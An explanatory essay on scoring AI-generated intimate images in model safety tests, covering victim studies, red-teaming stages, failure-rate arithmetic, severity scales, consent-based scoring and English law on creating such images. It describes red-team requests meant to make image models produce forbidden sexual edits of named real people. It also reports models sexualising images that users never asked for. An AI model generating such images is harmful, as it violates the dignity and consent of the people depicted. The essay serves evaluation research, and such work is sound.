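# Grading the severity of harm from AI-generated intimate images in model safety tests

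## Synthetic intimate images and how safety tests score them

A synthetic intimate image is a nude, sexual or sexualised image or video that software has made or altered, whether or not it shows a real person. Many companies that build image and video models forbid at least some of these images and test whether a model will produce them anyway. The simplest way to score these tests is to record a failure whenever the model produces a forbidden image. But this gives the same score to an edited photograph that puts a named coworker in underwear and an explicit scene between two adults who do not exist, and it is not obvious which is worse or how to decide.

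The literature has no agreed definitions, as *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) notes. *Traces of Abuse* (2026), a paper on criminal investigations, lists half a dozen competing abbreviations and points out that "deepfake" covers much more than sexual material. The broadest term in common use is image-based sexual abuse, which means taking, creating, sharing or threatening to share intimate images of a person without their consent. Legal scholars promoted it to replace "revenge porn", which *Beyond 'Revenge Porn'* (McGlynn, Rackley and Houghton, 2017) treated as one form within a wider range of abuse. A person depicted or threatened in this way is called a victim-survivor, or victim for short.

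Synthetic intimate images and image-based sexual abuse only partly overlap. A secretly filmed intimate video is abuse but isn't synthetic. An AI-generated explicit picture of an invented adult depicts no real person whose consent could be missing. A test that counts all "sexual images" together will mix synthetic abuse with other cases.

### What interviews with victims found

The early interview research dealt almost entirely with authentic images. For *Revenge porn and mental health*, Bates (2017) interviewed 18 women between February 2014 and January 2015 who identified as victims or survivors of revenge porn. Some had naked photographs of themselves spread across the web, some had them passed around a social circle, and others faced threats or blackmail. Nearly all the women described a general loss of trust in other people. Many had diagnoses of post-traumatic stress disorder, anxiety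 or depression, and some reported suicidal thoughts. The experience was so violating partly because they lost control over their own bodies. The women tended to cope through denial and heavy drinking soon after the event, and through counselling later.

In a larger, later study, *‘It’s Torture for the Soul’*, McGlynn, Johnson and colleagues (2020) interviewed 75 victims between November 2017 and July 2018, 25 each in the United Kingdom, Australia and New Zealand. They argued that a list of psychiatric symptoms leaves out much of the harm, and they grouped what people told them under five headings. "Social rupture" is a break that divides a life into before and after. "Constancy" means that the abuse has no end, because the pictures stay available and each new viewing repeats it. "Existential threat" is the fear that pictures will surface, or surface again, which led participants to check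 their phones and search pornography sites repeatedly. "Isolation" is withdrawal from friends, family and the internet. "Constrained liberty" is a lasting sense of being unsafe, in public places and around men, that limits what a person feels able to do.

Some of the gravest accounts involved no known viewer. One woman, still unsure whether the person threatening her would ever send the pictures, told the interviewers that she had taken an overdose. Another dreaded every email and message in case it brought news that someone had shared hers.

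McGlynn and colleagues also reported that the form or context of the abuse did not determine how much harm people suffered, or of what kind. This suggests that a category may not reliably indicate harm, but the evidence is weaker for categories based on what an image shows. The study explicitly compared perpetrators (abusive partners, casual partners, friends, housemates and strangers), but did not sort participants by how much the image showed. Only "a very small number" of the 75 had experienced digitally altered images, so separate evidence is needed on whether the findings apply to synthetic ones.

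Both studies relied on volunteers. McGlynn and colleagues recruited mostly through social media, and 67 of their participants were women and 51 were under 30. Such interviews can show what happens to some victims and how, but not what share of victims it happens to, and people who were less affected are presumably less likely to answer an advertisement. Surveys exist, but they cover image-based sexual abuse in general. One of them, a ten-country survey cited by Mento, Praticò and colleagues (2025) in *Psychological Violence in Image-Based Sexual Abuse (IBSA)*, found a prevalence of 22.6 per cent. For AI-generated material, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report*, describe the misuse as well documented but systematic data on its prevalence and severity as limited.

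Drawing on the 75 interviews, McGlynn and colleagues separate the wrong from the harm. The wrong is creating or sharing the image, or threatening to, without consent. It breaches a person's dignity, privacy and sexual autonomy whatever happens afterwards. The harm is what follows, and it varies with the person's circumstances. McGlynn and colleagues do not want the law to require proof of harm, partly because that would create an expectation of how a proper victim reacts. A tester faces a similar choice between scoring the act and scoring its likely results.

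### How a red-teaming exercise works

Red-teaming means testing a model by trying to make it produce forbidden output and recording what comes out. *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024), a discussion paper from Ofcom, the United Kingdom's online safety regulator, divides the process into four stages: assemble a team and set objectives, write requests and enter them into the model, analyse the outputs, and act on the findings. For the paper, which is not formal guidance, Ofcom's staff interviewed experts and firms, read the literature and took part in live exercises.

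Safety tests for sexual images of people start from a policy on what the model must not produce. Ofcom advises firms to define the harm clearly and give examples of content that meets the threshold. When Snap, the company behind Snapchat, hired outside testers through the security firm HackerOne, it gave them a list of images to try to generate. The list initially had about a hundred descriptions, drawn from Snap's terms of service and community guidelines.

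The team then prepares a set of requests. Some imitate an ordinary user with no improper intent, some imitate a user with bad intentions, and others test the filters. People can write the requests by hand or use a language model to expand a small set into a large one. Ofcom's fictional exercise on eating-disorder content uses 10,000 requests. The model being tested responds to each request with an image, a refusal or something irrelevant, and the team saves the result.

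A person or a program, such as a classifier that detects nudity, then judges whether each output breaks the policy. Both make mistakes. One interviewee told Ofcom that human reviewers often reach a saturation point after 20 hours of looking at material, and a model developer recalled classifiers that mistook belly buttons for sexual content.

Last, the team turns the judgements into a score. The usual one is the failure rate, the share of test requests that yield forbidden output, which the technical literature calls the attack success rate. If a judge gives each of n outputs a value J of 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, then

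failure rate = (J₁ + J₂ + … + Jₙ) / n.

Ofcom recommends that firms also set a threshold above which they will regard a model as unsafe. If a model scores above the threshold, the firm may retrain it, add filters or cancel the release.

Many evaluators already use scales finer than pass or fail. Ofcom's paper gives the example of ActiveFence, a safety company with a five-point scale. However, the levels the paper names separate kinds of safe behaviour: the model refused, did not recognise the request, or produced something irrelevant. They do not distinguish a mild forbidden image from a severe one.

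In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), Feffer, Sinha and colleagues examined six publicly reported red-teaming exercises and the research literature. They found no consensus on the scope, structure or assessment criteria of red-teaming.

### What a failure rate leaves out

Even as a plain count, the rate depends heavily on the judge. In *TEA* (2026), a paper on removing unwanted concepts from image models, NudeNet, a detector of exposed body parts, reported a nudity rate of 67.90 per cent on one set of images from an unmodified model. LlavaGuard, which rates whole images against a safety policy, flagged 11.50 per cent of the same images. Exposed skin on a clothed person can trigger NudeNet but does not by itself make an image unsafe under LlavaGuard's policy, so two such judges are likely to disagree about edits that put someone in revealing clothes.

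Tests of text models show the same dependence. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers. Of these, 66 reported an attack success rate, five developed their own definition of harm and 23 gave no definition. The researchers then applied eight automated judges to identical outputs from two language models. The judges' rates ranged from 1.9 to 7.7 per cent, while one researcher's hand labels gave 4.2 and 5.0 per cent. Two of the judges gave conflicting results about which model was more vulnerable.

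The arithmetic behind such disagreements is simple. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, write α for the true failure rate, TPR for the share of real failures that the judge catches and FPR for the share of acceptable outputs that it wrongly flags. The rate a tester should expect to measure is then

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

In their example, two models each truly fail half the time, and the judge is right about 80 per cent of the outputs from each. But the mix of missed failures and false alarms differs between the models, so the expected measured failure rates are 60 and 46 per cent. Judge errors can distort results more when failures are rare. Suppose a model truly fails on 2 per cent of requests, and a judge catches 90 per cent of failures but wrongly flags 5 per cent of acceptable images. The expected measured failure rate is then 6.7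 per cent, and nearly three quarters of the flagged images are false alarms.

Comparisons also need matching procedures. Chouldechova and colleagues calculate that a request with a 1 per cent chance of failing on a single try has about a 98 per cent chance of failing at least once in 392 tries. A rate that counts any failure among many tries therefore cannot be compared with one that allows a single try. The requests should match as well. Ofcom warns that bespoke red-team exercises are hard to compare for this reason, and it uses the term "benchmark test" for a fixed list of requests given to every model.

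Suppose two models receive the same 100 requests, one try each, and the judge makes no errors. Model A fails twice, both times by altering a photograph of a named adult colleague so that she appears in revealing clothing. (*@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (2026), a study of non-consensual synthetic intimate imagery on the social network X, takes its title from requests of this sort.) Model B also fails twice, both times by producing explicit images of adults who do not exist. Both models have a correctly measured failure rate of 2 per cent, so the rate does not help a company decide which model to fix first.

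A severity scale is meant to supply what is missing. It is a rule that assigns each output a level or number for how harmful it is. If w is the weight of an output, and acceptable outputs have weight 0, then

mean severity = (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ) / n.

If every failure has a weight of 1, the weighted score equals the failure rate. A tester who reports only the failure rate is therefore still making a judgement about severity, namely that all failures are equally bad. If an explicit image has a weight of 4 and a revealing-clothing edit has a weight of 1, Model A scores 0.02 and Model B scores 0.08. If instead an image of a real, named person has a weight of 4 and an image of no real person has a weight of 1, Model A scores 0.08 and Model B scores 0.02 for the same images.

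A graded scale still needs a cutoff for what counts as a failure. Using a single set of scores from 1 to 5, Wan and colleagues found a failure rate of 4.6 per cent when they counted scores of 3 or higher as failures, and 1.3 per cent when they counted only scores of 5.

Four properties are obvious candidates for weight in a severity score. Explicitness is how much nudity or sexual activity the image shows, and realism is how likely a viewer is to take it for an authentic photograph or recording. A judge can estimate both from the image alone. Identifiability is whether anyone can recognise the person depicted, and who can. It is harder to judge, because a face the tester doesn't know may be unmistakable to the depicted person's colleagues. Distribution is who receives or can find the image after it is made. A test contains almost no information about this because the images normally stay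 with the testing team, so any weight for distribution rests on a guess about whether a real user would post the image, send it to one person, or never show it to anyone (a creation-only case).

Whoever sets the weights can take one of three views. They can grade what the image shows, which makes Model B's explicit images the worse failures. They can treat every sexual image of a real person made without consent as a failure, whatever it shows, so that Model A's two edits count in full and Model B's images are left to a separate rule on explicit material. Or they can grade the expected consequences for the person depicted. Model B's images depict no real person who could be harmed, while the severity of Model A's edits would depend on who would recognise the colleague, who would see the images, and what would happen to her as a result.

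## Grading an image by what it shows

The case for grading an image by its content is practical. A judge can see nudity and sexual acts in a picture, but not whether anyone consented or what the consequences would be. A tester can write a rule about visible features, teach it to reviewers, build it into a classifier and reuse it to test a competitor's model. The rule also covers explicit images of invented adults, which matter to a company whose product has to be suitable for an office or a school.

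A severity scale also implies that an image that shows more is worse. Existing scales have different justifications for this because their designers had different harms in mind.

### From a research typology to sentencing categories

The best-known content scale for images of child sexual abuse is named after the COPINE project (Combating Paedophile Information Networks in Europe) at University College Cork. The project derived the scale's ten levels from more than 80,000 publicly available images, according to *The Challenges of Identifying and Classifying Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Kloess, Woodhams and colleagues, 2017). *The COPINE Project* (Quayle, 2008) explains why the scale was needed. Outside specialist police units, most people who worked on these cases had never seen the material, partly because possessing it was a crime in many countries, and they described it to one another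 in highly subjective terms. The scale gave them a shared vocabulary and was meant to indicate how the images victimised children.

Courts then adopted it for something else. The Sentencing Advisory Panel (2002), in *The Panel's Advice to the Court of Appeal*, condensed the ten levels to five, which it ordered "according to the degree of harm to the victims". The Panel acknowledged that COPINE's authors had not designed the scheme for courts, and it merged levels partly to prevent arguments over where a particular image belonged. The Sentencing Council's *Sexual Offences Definitive Guideline*, in force in England and Wales from April 2014, reduced the five levels to three categories:

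- Category A: penetrative sexual activity, sexual activity with an animal, or sadism.
- Category B: non-penetrative sexual activity.
- Category C: other indecent images.

JD Spicer Zeb's *Indecent Images Sentencing Guidelines (2026)*, a law firm's guide, lists the same three categories and mentions that the guideline was revised in April 2024. The table below compares the schemes. Its last column applies the Council's definitions to the older levels.

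| COPINE level | Sentencing Advisory Panel level | Sentencing Council category |
|---|---|---|
| 1: ordinary pictures whose context or arrangement by a collector is inappropriate | none | none |
| 2 to 6: nudity or posing, no sexual activity | 1 | C, if indecent |
| 7: sexual activity with no adult involved | 2 | A or B |
| 8: non-penetrative assault by an adult | 3 | B |
| 9: penetrative assault by an adult | 4 | A |
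| 10: sadism, or sexual activity with an animal | 5 | A |

Ranking photographs of abuse in this way makes sense. As the Panel pointed out, an image of a child in explicit sexual activity records a serious crime, so its content is evidence of what someone did to the child. That reasoning doesn't apply to a synthetic intimate image of an adult, because the act it shows never took place. The image's explicitness reflects what the user requested and the model produced.

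The Panel placed possession of computer-made "pseudo-photographs" at the lowest level of seriousness because making them involved no actual abuse. One or two respondents to its consultation objected that viewers can't always tell such images from real ones. The Panel kept its position on possession, but considered it irrelevant whether the images were real once an offender showed or distributed them.

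The letter categories can still depend on what the image shows. The Public Defender Service's *Sentencing* summarises R v Jaycock, a 2024 appeal about composites that placed children's faces on adult bodies. The appellant had eight images in Category A and two in Category B, although the acts shown had not happened to the children whose faces appeared. The court had to decide whether to treat such images as possession or production.

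The Sentencing Council sets the starting point for a sentence by both the image's category letter and what the offender did. Possessing a Category A image, the most explicit kind, has a starting point of one year in custody, while producing a Category C image, the least explicit kind, has a starting point of 18 months. Putting images where many people might view them is an aggravating factor, and so is knowing the child. A tester who uses only the letters leaves out the offender's conduct and these aggravating factors.

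Quayle also objected that courts were increasingly using the typology to measure how serious an offence was, or even how dangerous the offender was. She found little evidence that the content of someone's collection predicted their risk of committing a contact offence.

### Whether judges agree

Kloess and colleagues tested how reliably people could apply the British rules. Five coders, four of them police employees, independently examined images from a completed case and decided whether each one was an indecent image of a child. Each pair of coders had between 1,212 and 2,233 images in common.

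The researchers measured agreement with kappa, which discounts the agreement that two coders would reach by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa ranged from 0.39 to 0.73, and most pairs fell below 0.61, the study's threshold for acceptable agreement. The pair with the lowest kappa still agreed on 87 per cent of images, but most images were clearly outside the definition. By the kappa formula, chance alone would have produced agreement on about 79 per cent.

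These figures weaken the claim that content is easy to judge, but less than they first seem to. The coders were deciding whether an image counted at all, not which category it belonged to, and they had most difficulty telling teenagers from young adults. They told the researchers that images of clear sexual activity were easy to classify. Of 36 disputed images the study selected for discussion, 22 were in Category C and seven in A or B. Agreement is therefore likely to be best at the explicit end of a scale and worst near the bottom, where the grade depends on posing, clothing and context. Edits that put a clothed person in underwear fall at the lower end.

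### What a commercial filter grades

Commercial filters apply the same idea to everyday moderation. According to Microsoft's *Azure AI Content Safety Frequently Asked Questions*, its older moderation service gave a yes-or-no answer for each type of content, while its current service, Azure AI Content Safety, returns graded levels. The text classifier uses a scale from 0 to 7, while the image classifier returns only 0, 2, 4 or 6, meaning safe, low, medium and high.

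Microsoft defines the four levels for sexual images as follows:

- Safe: sexually related imagery in a general sense, such as non-sexual nudity, clothing, hugging or material on sexual health.
- Low: sexually suggestive behaviour, including fashion modelling, nudity in art and "racy display".
- Medium: erotic or pornographic scenes with nude or semi-nude participants, where the image does not show penetration or partly hides the sexual activity.
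- High: explicit, detailed depictions of sexual organs and acts, including illegal acts.

Microsoft also says the number should indicate "the severity of the consequences of showing the flagged content". That is a sensible aim for a moderation service, since a platform has to decide whether to show an image to its users. But the definitions grade only what the image shows. On the most natural reading, a picture of a professional model in underwear and an edited image that puts a named accountant in the same underwear would both score low, even though showing them to the accountant's colleagues would have very different consequences.

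Nudity detectors such as NudeNet are an even narrower way to grade an image. They give a confidence score to each exposed body part they find, and the tester decides which parts and what confidence count as a failure. This method is cheap and repeatable, but it builds a cut-off into the tool before anyone has discussed severity.

### How academic benchmarks score sexual content

Li, Shi and colleagues, in *T2ISafety*, offer a typical example of a large benchmark. They gave image models 2,669 fixed requests, of which 1,787 concerned "toxicity". This heading covers sexual content, hate, humiliation, violence, illegal activity and disturbing images. A further 646 concerned privacy, and the rest tested fairness. The headline measure for toxicity and privacy is the safety rate, the share of outputs that the judge considers safe:

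safety rate = 1 − failure rate.

Stable Diffusion 1.5, an openly available image model, had a safety rate of 0.391 on the sexual requests, so about 61 of every 100 outputs were unsafe. Li and colleagues then tested versions of the model that other researchers had altered to "erase" unwanted concepts. The most successful method, MACE, raised the rate to 0.899, or about 10 unsafe outputs in 100. A content score works best in comparisons like this one, where the requests and the judge stay the same and only the model changes, so an engineer can see that the alteration worked.

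However, the score does not reflect severity, because every unsafe sexual image lowers the safety rate by the same amount. The overall toxicity score, which rose from 0.527 to 0.799, averages the six category rates equally, so a one-percentage-point change in the rate for sexual images affects it as much as the same change in the rate for disturbing images.

To automate the scoring, Li and colleagues trained their own judge, ImageGuard, on images that people had labelled. Two annotators marked each image as safe or unsafe and named the category, and a third joined in when they disagreed. The researchers compared judges by F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged images that the judge was right to flag) with recall (the share of true failures that it caught):

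F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

On the toxicity images, where a judge also had to name the correct category, ImageGuard scored 0.779, OpenAI's GPT-4o 0.470 and LlavaGuard 0.400. Judges tended to do well on the datasets they came with and badly on others. One classifier, Multiheaded, scored 0.942 on its own dataset and 0.175 on a collection of real photographs.

Sexual content does seem easier for machines to judge than some other harms. The evidence comes from Hao, Srinivasan and colleagues (2025), in *Harm Amplification in Text-to-Image Models*, who were studying a different problem: models that return a sexual or violent picture when the user asked for nothing of the kind. They write H(t) for the harm level of the request, H(i) for that of the image, and τ for a margin that the tester chooses. Harm amplification occurs when

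H(i) > H(t) + τ.

Suppose a request for a person walking on a beach has a sexual-content score of 0.1 and the resulting image scores 0.7. The image's score is 0.6 higher than the request's, so it counts as amplification with a margin of 0.3 but not with a margin of 0.65. Hao and colleagues leave the choice of margin to those responsible for a particular product, with advice from a wider range of people.

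They propose three ways to make the comparison. The first scores the images from a large set of ordinary requests (497,157 in their study), groups the requests by how sexual they are, and sets a threshold near the 95th percentile of image scores in each group. A new image counts if it exceeds the threshold for requests like its own. The second, called "bucket flip", sorts requests and images into the same five bands and counts any image that lands in a higher band than its request. The third needs no specialised classifier. It uses CLIP, a model that represents words and pictures in the same mathematical space, to measure whether the picture is closer than the request to a list of sexual words.

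Hao and colleagues checked all three against human labels on 1,125 pairs of requests and images. The bucket flip had a precision of 0.910 and a recall of 0.950 for sexual content, but only 0.708 and 0.554 for violence. The labels also showed that images of people perceived as women were more sexual than the request significantly more often than images of people perceived as men, a kind of pattern that testers can find without any information about victims.

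The human labels, though, measure agreement among raters rather than the severity of an image. Five or six raters said whether sexually explicit content was present, and the score was the proportion who said yes. A fairly mild image scores 1.0 if every rater says yes, and even the most extreme image can't score higher.

Harm amplification also gives an odd result for deliberate abuse. If a user openly asks for an explicit image of a named colleague and the model complies, the request and the image might both score 0.9, so there would be no amplification. The measure works as intended, because it was designed to detect harm that the model adds without being asked, but it would be a poor guide to which images hurt the people in them.

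### How the cut-off changes the result

The choice of cut-off can decide which of two models looks safer. For example, suppose two hypothetical models each receive 1,000 requests. Model C produces 80 images at the low level, 15 at medium and 5 at high. Model D produces 10 at low, 20 at medium and 20 at high. All other outputs are safe.

| Failures start at | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 10.0% | 5.0% |
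| Medium | 2.0% | 4.0% |
| High | 0.5% | 2.0% |

Model C's result is twice as bad as Model D's with the cut-off at low and half as bad with the cut-off at medium, although the images and the judge are the same. If a company publishes one of these figures without naming the cut-off, readers learn very little from it. The names of the cut-offs can also be misleading. In Microsoft's settings, a threshold of "low" blocks the most because it flags everything from the low level upwards, yet the documentation labels it the least restrictive setting.

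Averaging the levels avoids a cut-off but requires a choice of value for each level. With the values that Microsoft's image classifier returns (0, 2, 4 and 6), Model C has a mean of 0.25 and Model D a mean of 0.22, so C is slightly worse. With weights of 0, 1, 10 and 100, C scores 0.73 and D scores 2.21, so D is worse. The average depends on how the step from low to medium compares in size with the step from medium to high, but the definitions only put the levels in order.

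Suppose that 60 of Model C's 80 low-level images are edits that put named adult colleagues in underwear. A cut-off at medium excludes all 60 from the score. A company might have a good reason for that cut-off, such as not wanting to count swimwear advertisements as failures.

### Real people, consent and audience

The scale misses those 60 edits because it doesn't record what distinguishes them from an advertisement. None of Microsoft's four levels depends on whether the person in the picture is real. The COPINE levels didn't need this distinction because the researchers built them from images of real children.

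Consent is also missing. Quayle notes that children cannot consent, so a scale for child abuse images can leave it out. For images of adults, the harm often depends entirely on consent. Microsoft's high level does include rape and voyeurism, but a classifier can recognise these only if the image shows them. An edited holiday photograph gives no sign that its subject objected, and the same picture would be unobjectionable if she had made it herself.

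The levels also don't reflect who sees an image. The Sentencing Advisory Panel regarded wide distribution as intrinsically more harmful than a swap between two or three people, partly because of the shame it causes victims, but it dealt with distribution under the offender's conduct and left it out of the five levels. Quayle describes a victim who was afraid every time the post arrived, in case it brought photographs that her mother would see, and grading those photographs on a ten-level scale would not record that fear.

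### Whether separate categories cover likeness

A defender of content grading could reply that a company can grade explicitness and enforce a separate rule about real people's likenesses. Some developers have such rules. This approach is reasonable, but it works only if the likeness rule exists, covers the people at risk, and is combined with the explicitness grade.

Microsoft's preset harm categories are hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, and none covers the use of a real person's likeness. According to Microsoft's *Transparency Note*, customers can define their own categories, so each customer would have to create one for likeness. Even then, a classifier given only the image could not determine whether the person shown had consented.

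T2ISafety comes closer, because its privacy heading includes a category for public figures. The other two privacy categories are identity documents and intellectual property, so an image of a colleague or former partner who isn't famous fits none of the three. The public figures category also covers non-sexual images, and one of its example requests is for Michael Jackson singing in the dark. When an image is unsafe in more than one way, the annotators record only the predominant category, so a sexual image of a famous person counts as either sexual content or a public figure, but not both.

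Keeping both the sexual-content and likeness labels helps only if the tester also counts the images that break both rules. Suppose Model E produces ten explicit images of invented adults and ten ordinary portraits of named people, which break a likeness rule. Model F produces ten explicit images of named people and ten landscapes. Both models have ten sexual failures and ten likeness failures, so reports that give only separate totals are identical. If each image can have only one label and sexual content takes priority, Model F has no likeness failures and looks safer than Model E. Neither Microsoft's severity levels nor the T2ISafety safety rate counts the images that break both rules.

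### Checks against victims' outcomes

The natural way to test a severity scale would be to grade the images of a group of victims and check whether those with higher-graded images fared worse. None of the documents behind these scales reports such a comparison. Li and colleagues and Hao and colleagues validated their automated judges against human labels, which tests whether the judges agree with people about what an image shows. Microsoft ties its levels to the consequences of showing an image and gives definitions and examples, but no data on those consequences.

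The closest thing to a validation study is *Assessing the internal structure of the COPINE scale*, an online survey of postgraduate students and psychological staff in New Zealand's correctional service. Participants read verbal descriptions of the ten levels and rated how serious an offence each one represented. They agreed closely with one another, and their ratings generally rose with the level, though they ranked two levels, posing and explicit sexual activity, differently from the original scale. This is decent evidence that the scale matches the intuitions of educated onlookers, but the survey did not test whether those intuitions match what happens to the people in the pictures.

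When the Panel adapted COPINE for sentencing in 2002, there was little evidence with which to run the better test. Six years later, Quayle could list only four substantial studies of children whom abusers had photographed or filmed, and in all of them it was hard to separate the effects of the images from those of the abuse itself. She concluded that researchers still knew considerably more about the offenders than about the children in the images.

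## Treating every sexual image of a real person as a failure

A tester who puts consent at the centre asks three yes-or-no questions about an output. Is it sexual? Does it depict a real person? Did that person agree to it? Write S, R and C for the answers, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The judge's value for the output is then

J = S × R × (1 − C).

An image counts as a failure only if it is sexual, shows a real person and lacks that person's consent. How much a sexual image shows makes no difference. In the earlier example, Model A's two edits of a named colleague are failures and Model B's explicit images of invented adults are not, so Model A's failure rate is 2 per cent and Model B's is zero. Model C's 60 edits of named colleagues in underwear, which a medium cut-off did not count, give it a failure rate of at least 6 per cent.

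### Why making the image is already a wrong

Clare McGlynn, a law professor at Durham University and co-author of the study of 75 victims, has argued for years that the law should cover making these images as well as distributing them. In Durham University's *Deepfake porn* (2024), she wrote that a law against distribution alone ignores the earlier violation of creating the material without consent. She wanted to stop the practice at its root, though she did not regard criminal justice as the only or even the main remedy. She also called for civil powers that would let judges order platforms and perpetrators to delete images.

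McGlynn and Toparlak, in *The 'new voyeurism'*, liken creating a sexual image of a real person with AI to voyeurism. The comparison is apt because a voyeur wrongs someone by watching, whether or not he shows anyone else what he saw.

Some of McGlynn's other arguments are about consequences. *Criminalising the Creation and Solicitation of Sexually Explicit Deepfakes* (McGlynn, 2024), a briefing for a private member's bill, lists the risk of further videos and possible distribution, damage to reputation and career, and a deep loss of trust. These are good reasons to ban creation, but the risks differ from case to case, so they could equally justify ranking images by their likely effects. Counting every image equally has to be justified by a wrong that is fully present whenever someone makes one.

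Philosophers have tried to identify what is distinctly wrong with deepfakes. One detailed attempt is de Ruiter's (2021) *The Distinct Wrong of Deepfakes*, which starts from the observation that deepfakes are most useful when a person is unable or unwilling to appear in genuine footage. If she is unable, the technology can help her, as when software recreates the voice of someone who can no longer speak. If she is unwilling, the maker overrides her will and uses her merely as a means to his own ends, which Kant's ethics forbids.

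This doesn't explain why misusing a face or voice is especially serious, since Kant identifies a person mainly with the mind and the will. De Ruiter therefore adds that our faces and voices are central to our social identity, and that a realistic fake disrupts how we form that identity with other people. She concludes that people have a moral right to influence how others realistically portray them. A pornographic deepfake made without consent wrongs the person in it even if it doesn't damage their reputation and, she writes, "even if nobody other than the target were to see it".

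De Ruiter's argument supports a broader rule than the one testers would use, because the right she describes applies to any realistic portrayal that the person would object to, including a fabricated political speech. A tester who counts only sexual images therefore needs a reason to single them out. De Ruiter also considers whether the fake deceives viewers and what its maker intended, and the testers' rule includes neither factor.

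Rini and Cohen's *Deepfakes, Deep Harms* (2022) describes forum users who casually ordered videos of particular actresses in particular sex acts. In these videos, a figure with a real woman's face does whatever the user wants, and Rini and Cohen call this power over her "virtual domination". The idea fits videos of sex acts best, but it plausibly extends to an edit that puts a colleague in underwear, because the user is still deciding how her body appears for his own purposes.

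Rini and Cohen also argue that a deepfake can hurt someone even if nobody believes it. A politician who has to call a press conference to deny an absurd sex video has suffered what they call "illocutionary harm", because someone has forced him to speak publicly about something he had every right not to discuss. This is a good reason not to excuse an image because it carries an "AI-generated" label, but it gives little support for counting all images equally, since nobody has to deny an image that no one else has heard of.

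*Deepfakes at face value* argues that a deepfake can be wrong even if it hurts no one, because its maker takes over the depicted person's decision about how others may use her image. The philosopher Claire Benn reaches a similar position on pornography. According to Stone's summary in *Claire Benn on Deepfakes, Pornography and Consent*, she holds that using anyone's likeness in such content requires permission.

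### From a wrong to a count

Even if every sexual image made without consent wrongs the person depicted, some could be worse wrongs than others. Stealing a bicycle and stealing someone's life savings both violate property rights, but stealing the savings is worse. Supporters of counting these images without ranking their severity therefore need an additional argument.

Supporters of this rule could say that the person making the image needed the same permission in every case. Giving an underwear edit a quarter of the weight of an explicit image would then suggest that consent mattered only a quarter as much. But this argument works only if the missing permission is the whole wrong. Every thief lacks the owner's permission, yet stealing a bicycle is less serious than stealing something far more valuable.

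A more modest argument is that testers know too little about the person depicted, or about who would see the image, to rank one failure above another. McGlynn and colleagues found that the form of abuse did not determine how much people suffered, which gives this argument some support. It is also easier to defend because it doesn't require all the wrongs to be equal. But if studies showed that some visible feature reliably predicted worse outcomes, testers would have a reason to weight that feature.

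### A private image and a private fantasy

A philosophical puzzle from 2020, known as the pervert's dilemma, puts pressure on the idea that creation is always wrong. It consists of three claims:

- Making a pornographic deepfake of someone without consent is wrong.
- Having a private sexual fantasy about someone without consent is normally not wrong.
- If the person can never find out about the deepfake and nobody can distribute it, no morally relevant difference separates it from the fantasy.

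Each claim is plausible, but they can't all be true. The conditions in the last claim rule out any appeal to the person's distress or reputation. The extra effort of making a deepfake doesn't resolve the conflict either, because an elaborate fantasy is no worse than a fleeting one, and a deepfake made with one click still seems wrong.

The solution proposed along with the puzzle is to judge the practice as a whole. On this view, the hidden video considered alone is as permissible as the fantasy. But deepfake pornography as a practice helps reduce women to sexual objects, even if no single video is to blame. Sexual fantasy in general has no comparable role in gender inequality.

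This solution abandons the claim that the maker of a hidden video wrongs the woman in it. However, it suits a safety tester better than a judge, because the tester is assessing a model that may serve millions of users, and such a model supports the practice itself. The solution also suggests that an image of an actress is worse than one of a powerful man, whereas under the consent rule each counts as one failure.

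De Ruiter's view suggests a different solution, rejecting the last claim, because a deepfake is a realistic portrayal that exists outside anyone's head and the person depicted has a right to influence such portrayals. Her example doesn't quite settle the matter, because the target in it may see the video, while the target in the puzzle never learns of it. *Deepfakes at face value* deals with harmless cases directly. A sceptic can still ask why a person's authority over her image should extend to a file that only its maker will ever see, and whether it also covers a realistic pencil drawing that the artist destroys the same day.

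The puzzle assumes that most people find the hidden deepfake wrong. For a submission to NIST, the US standards agency, Redmiles, Bargal and colleagues (2024) asked 315 Americans to imagine that an intimate partner had used AI to make a video of them performing a sexual act, and that they did not know the video existed. Respondents largely judged making the video unacceptable, but they agreed much less about whether seeking out such videos was acceptable. The scenario did not rule out a leak, so some respondents may have been reacting to that risk.

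The puzzle's conditions are never certain to hold with a real image model. Someone can copy the file, and a user who meant to keep it private can change his mind. This chance of exposure is enough reason for a company to block the image, but it is higher in some cases than in others, so a tester who relies on it is already grading expected consequences. Whether people suffer when an image is created but not shared is a separate, empirical question.

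### Creation as a crime in England and Wales

Since 6 February 2026, it has been a crime in England and Wales to create an intimate image of an adult without consent, or to ask for one. Parliament added both offences to the Sexual Offences Act 2003 through section 138 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*. In *Non-consensual Intimate Images* (2026), the law firm Wiggin attributes the timing to the controversy over users generating edited sexualised images with Grok, the AI tool on X. Some people had already accused the government of acting too slowly.

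A person commits the creation offence if

- he intentionally creates an image that appears to be a photograph or film of another person,
- the image appears to show an adult in an intimate state, and
- the person depicted does not consent, and he does not reasonably believe that she does.

Prosecutors don't have to prove that the defendant shared the image, planned to share it or wanted to cause distress. Every image carries the same maximum penalty of a fine, six months in prison or both. The maximum prison term will rise to 51 weeks if a separate sentencing provision takes effect.

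The offence closely resembles the formula for J but covers fewer images. Section 66D of the 2003 Act defines an intimate state to include sexual acts, nudity and intimate parts covered only by underwear, so an edit that puts someone in ordinary swimwear may fall outside it. The offence also excludes cartoons, because they don't look like photographs, and alterations to a genuine photograph that add no other person and reveal nothing intimate that the original did not. A company could reasonably decide to count all three.

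The offence sets a threshold with no levels of explicitness, but a court can still grade seriousness by choosing a sentence anywhere up to the maximum. Deciding whether someone broke the rule is separate from deciding how serious the breach was, and a count of failures measures only how often the rule was broken.

A test request for an intimate image of a real adult could be a crime even if the model refuses, because a person commits the request offence whether or not an image results. The Act provides a defence of reasonable excuse, but the accused has to prove it. A safer option is to recruit adult volunteers, since the Act recognises general consent as well as consent to a particular image. The tester would then set C to 0 to score each output as if the volunteer had not agreed.

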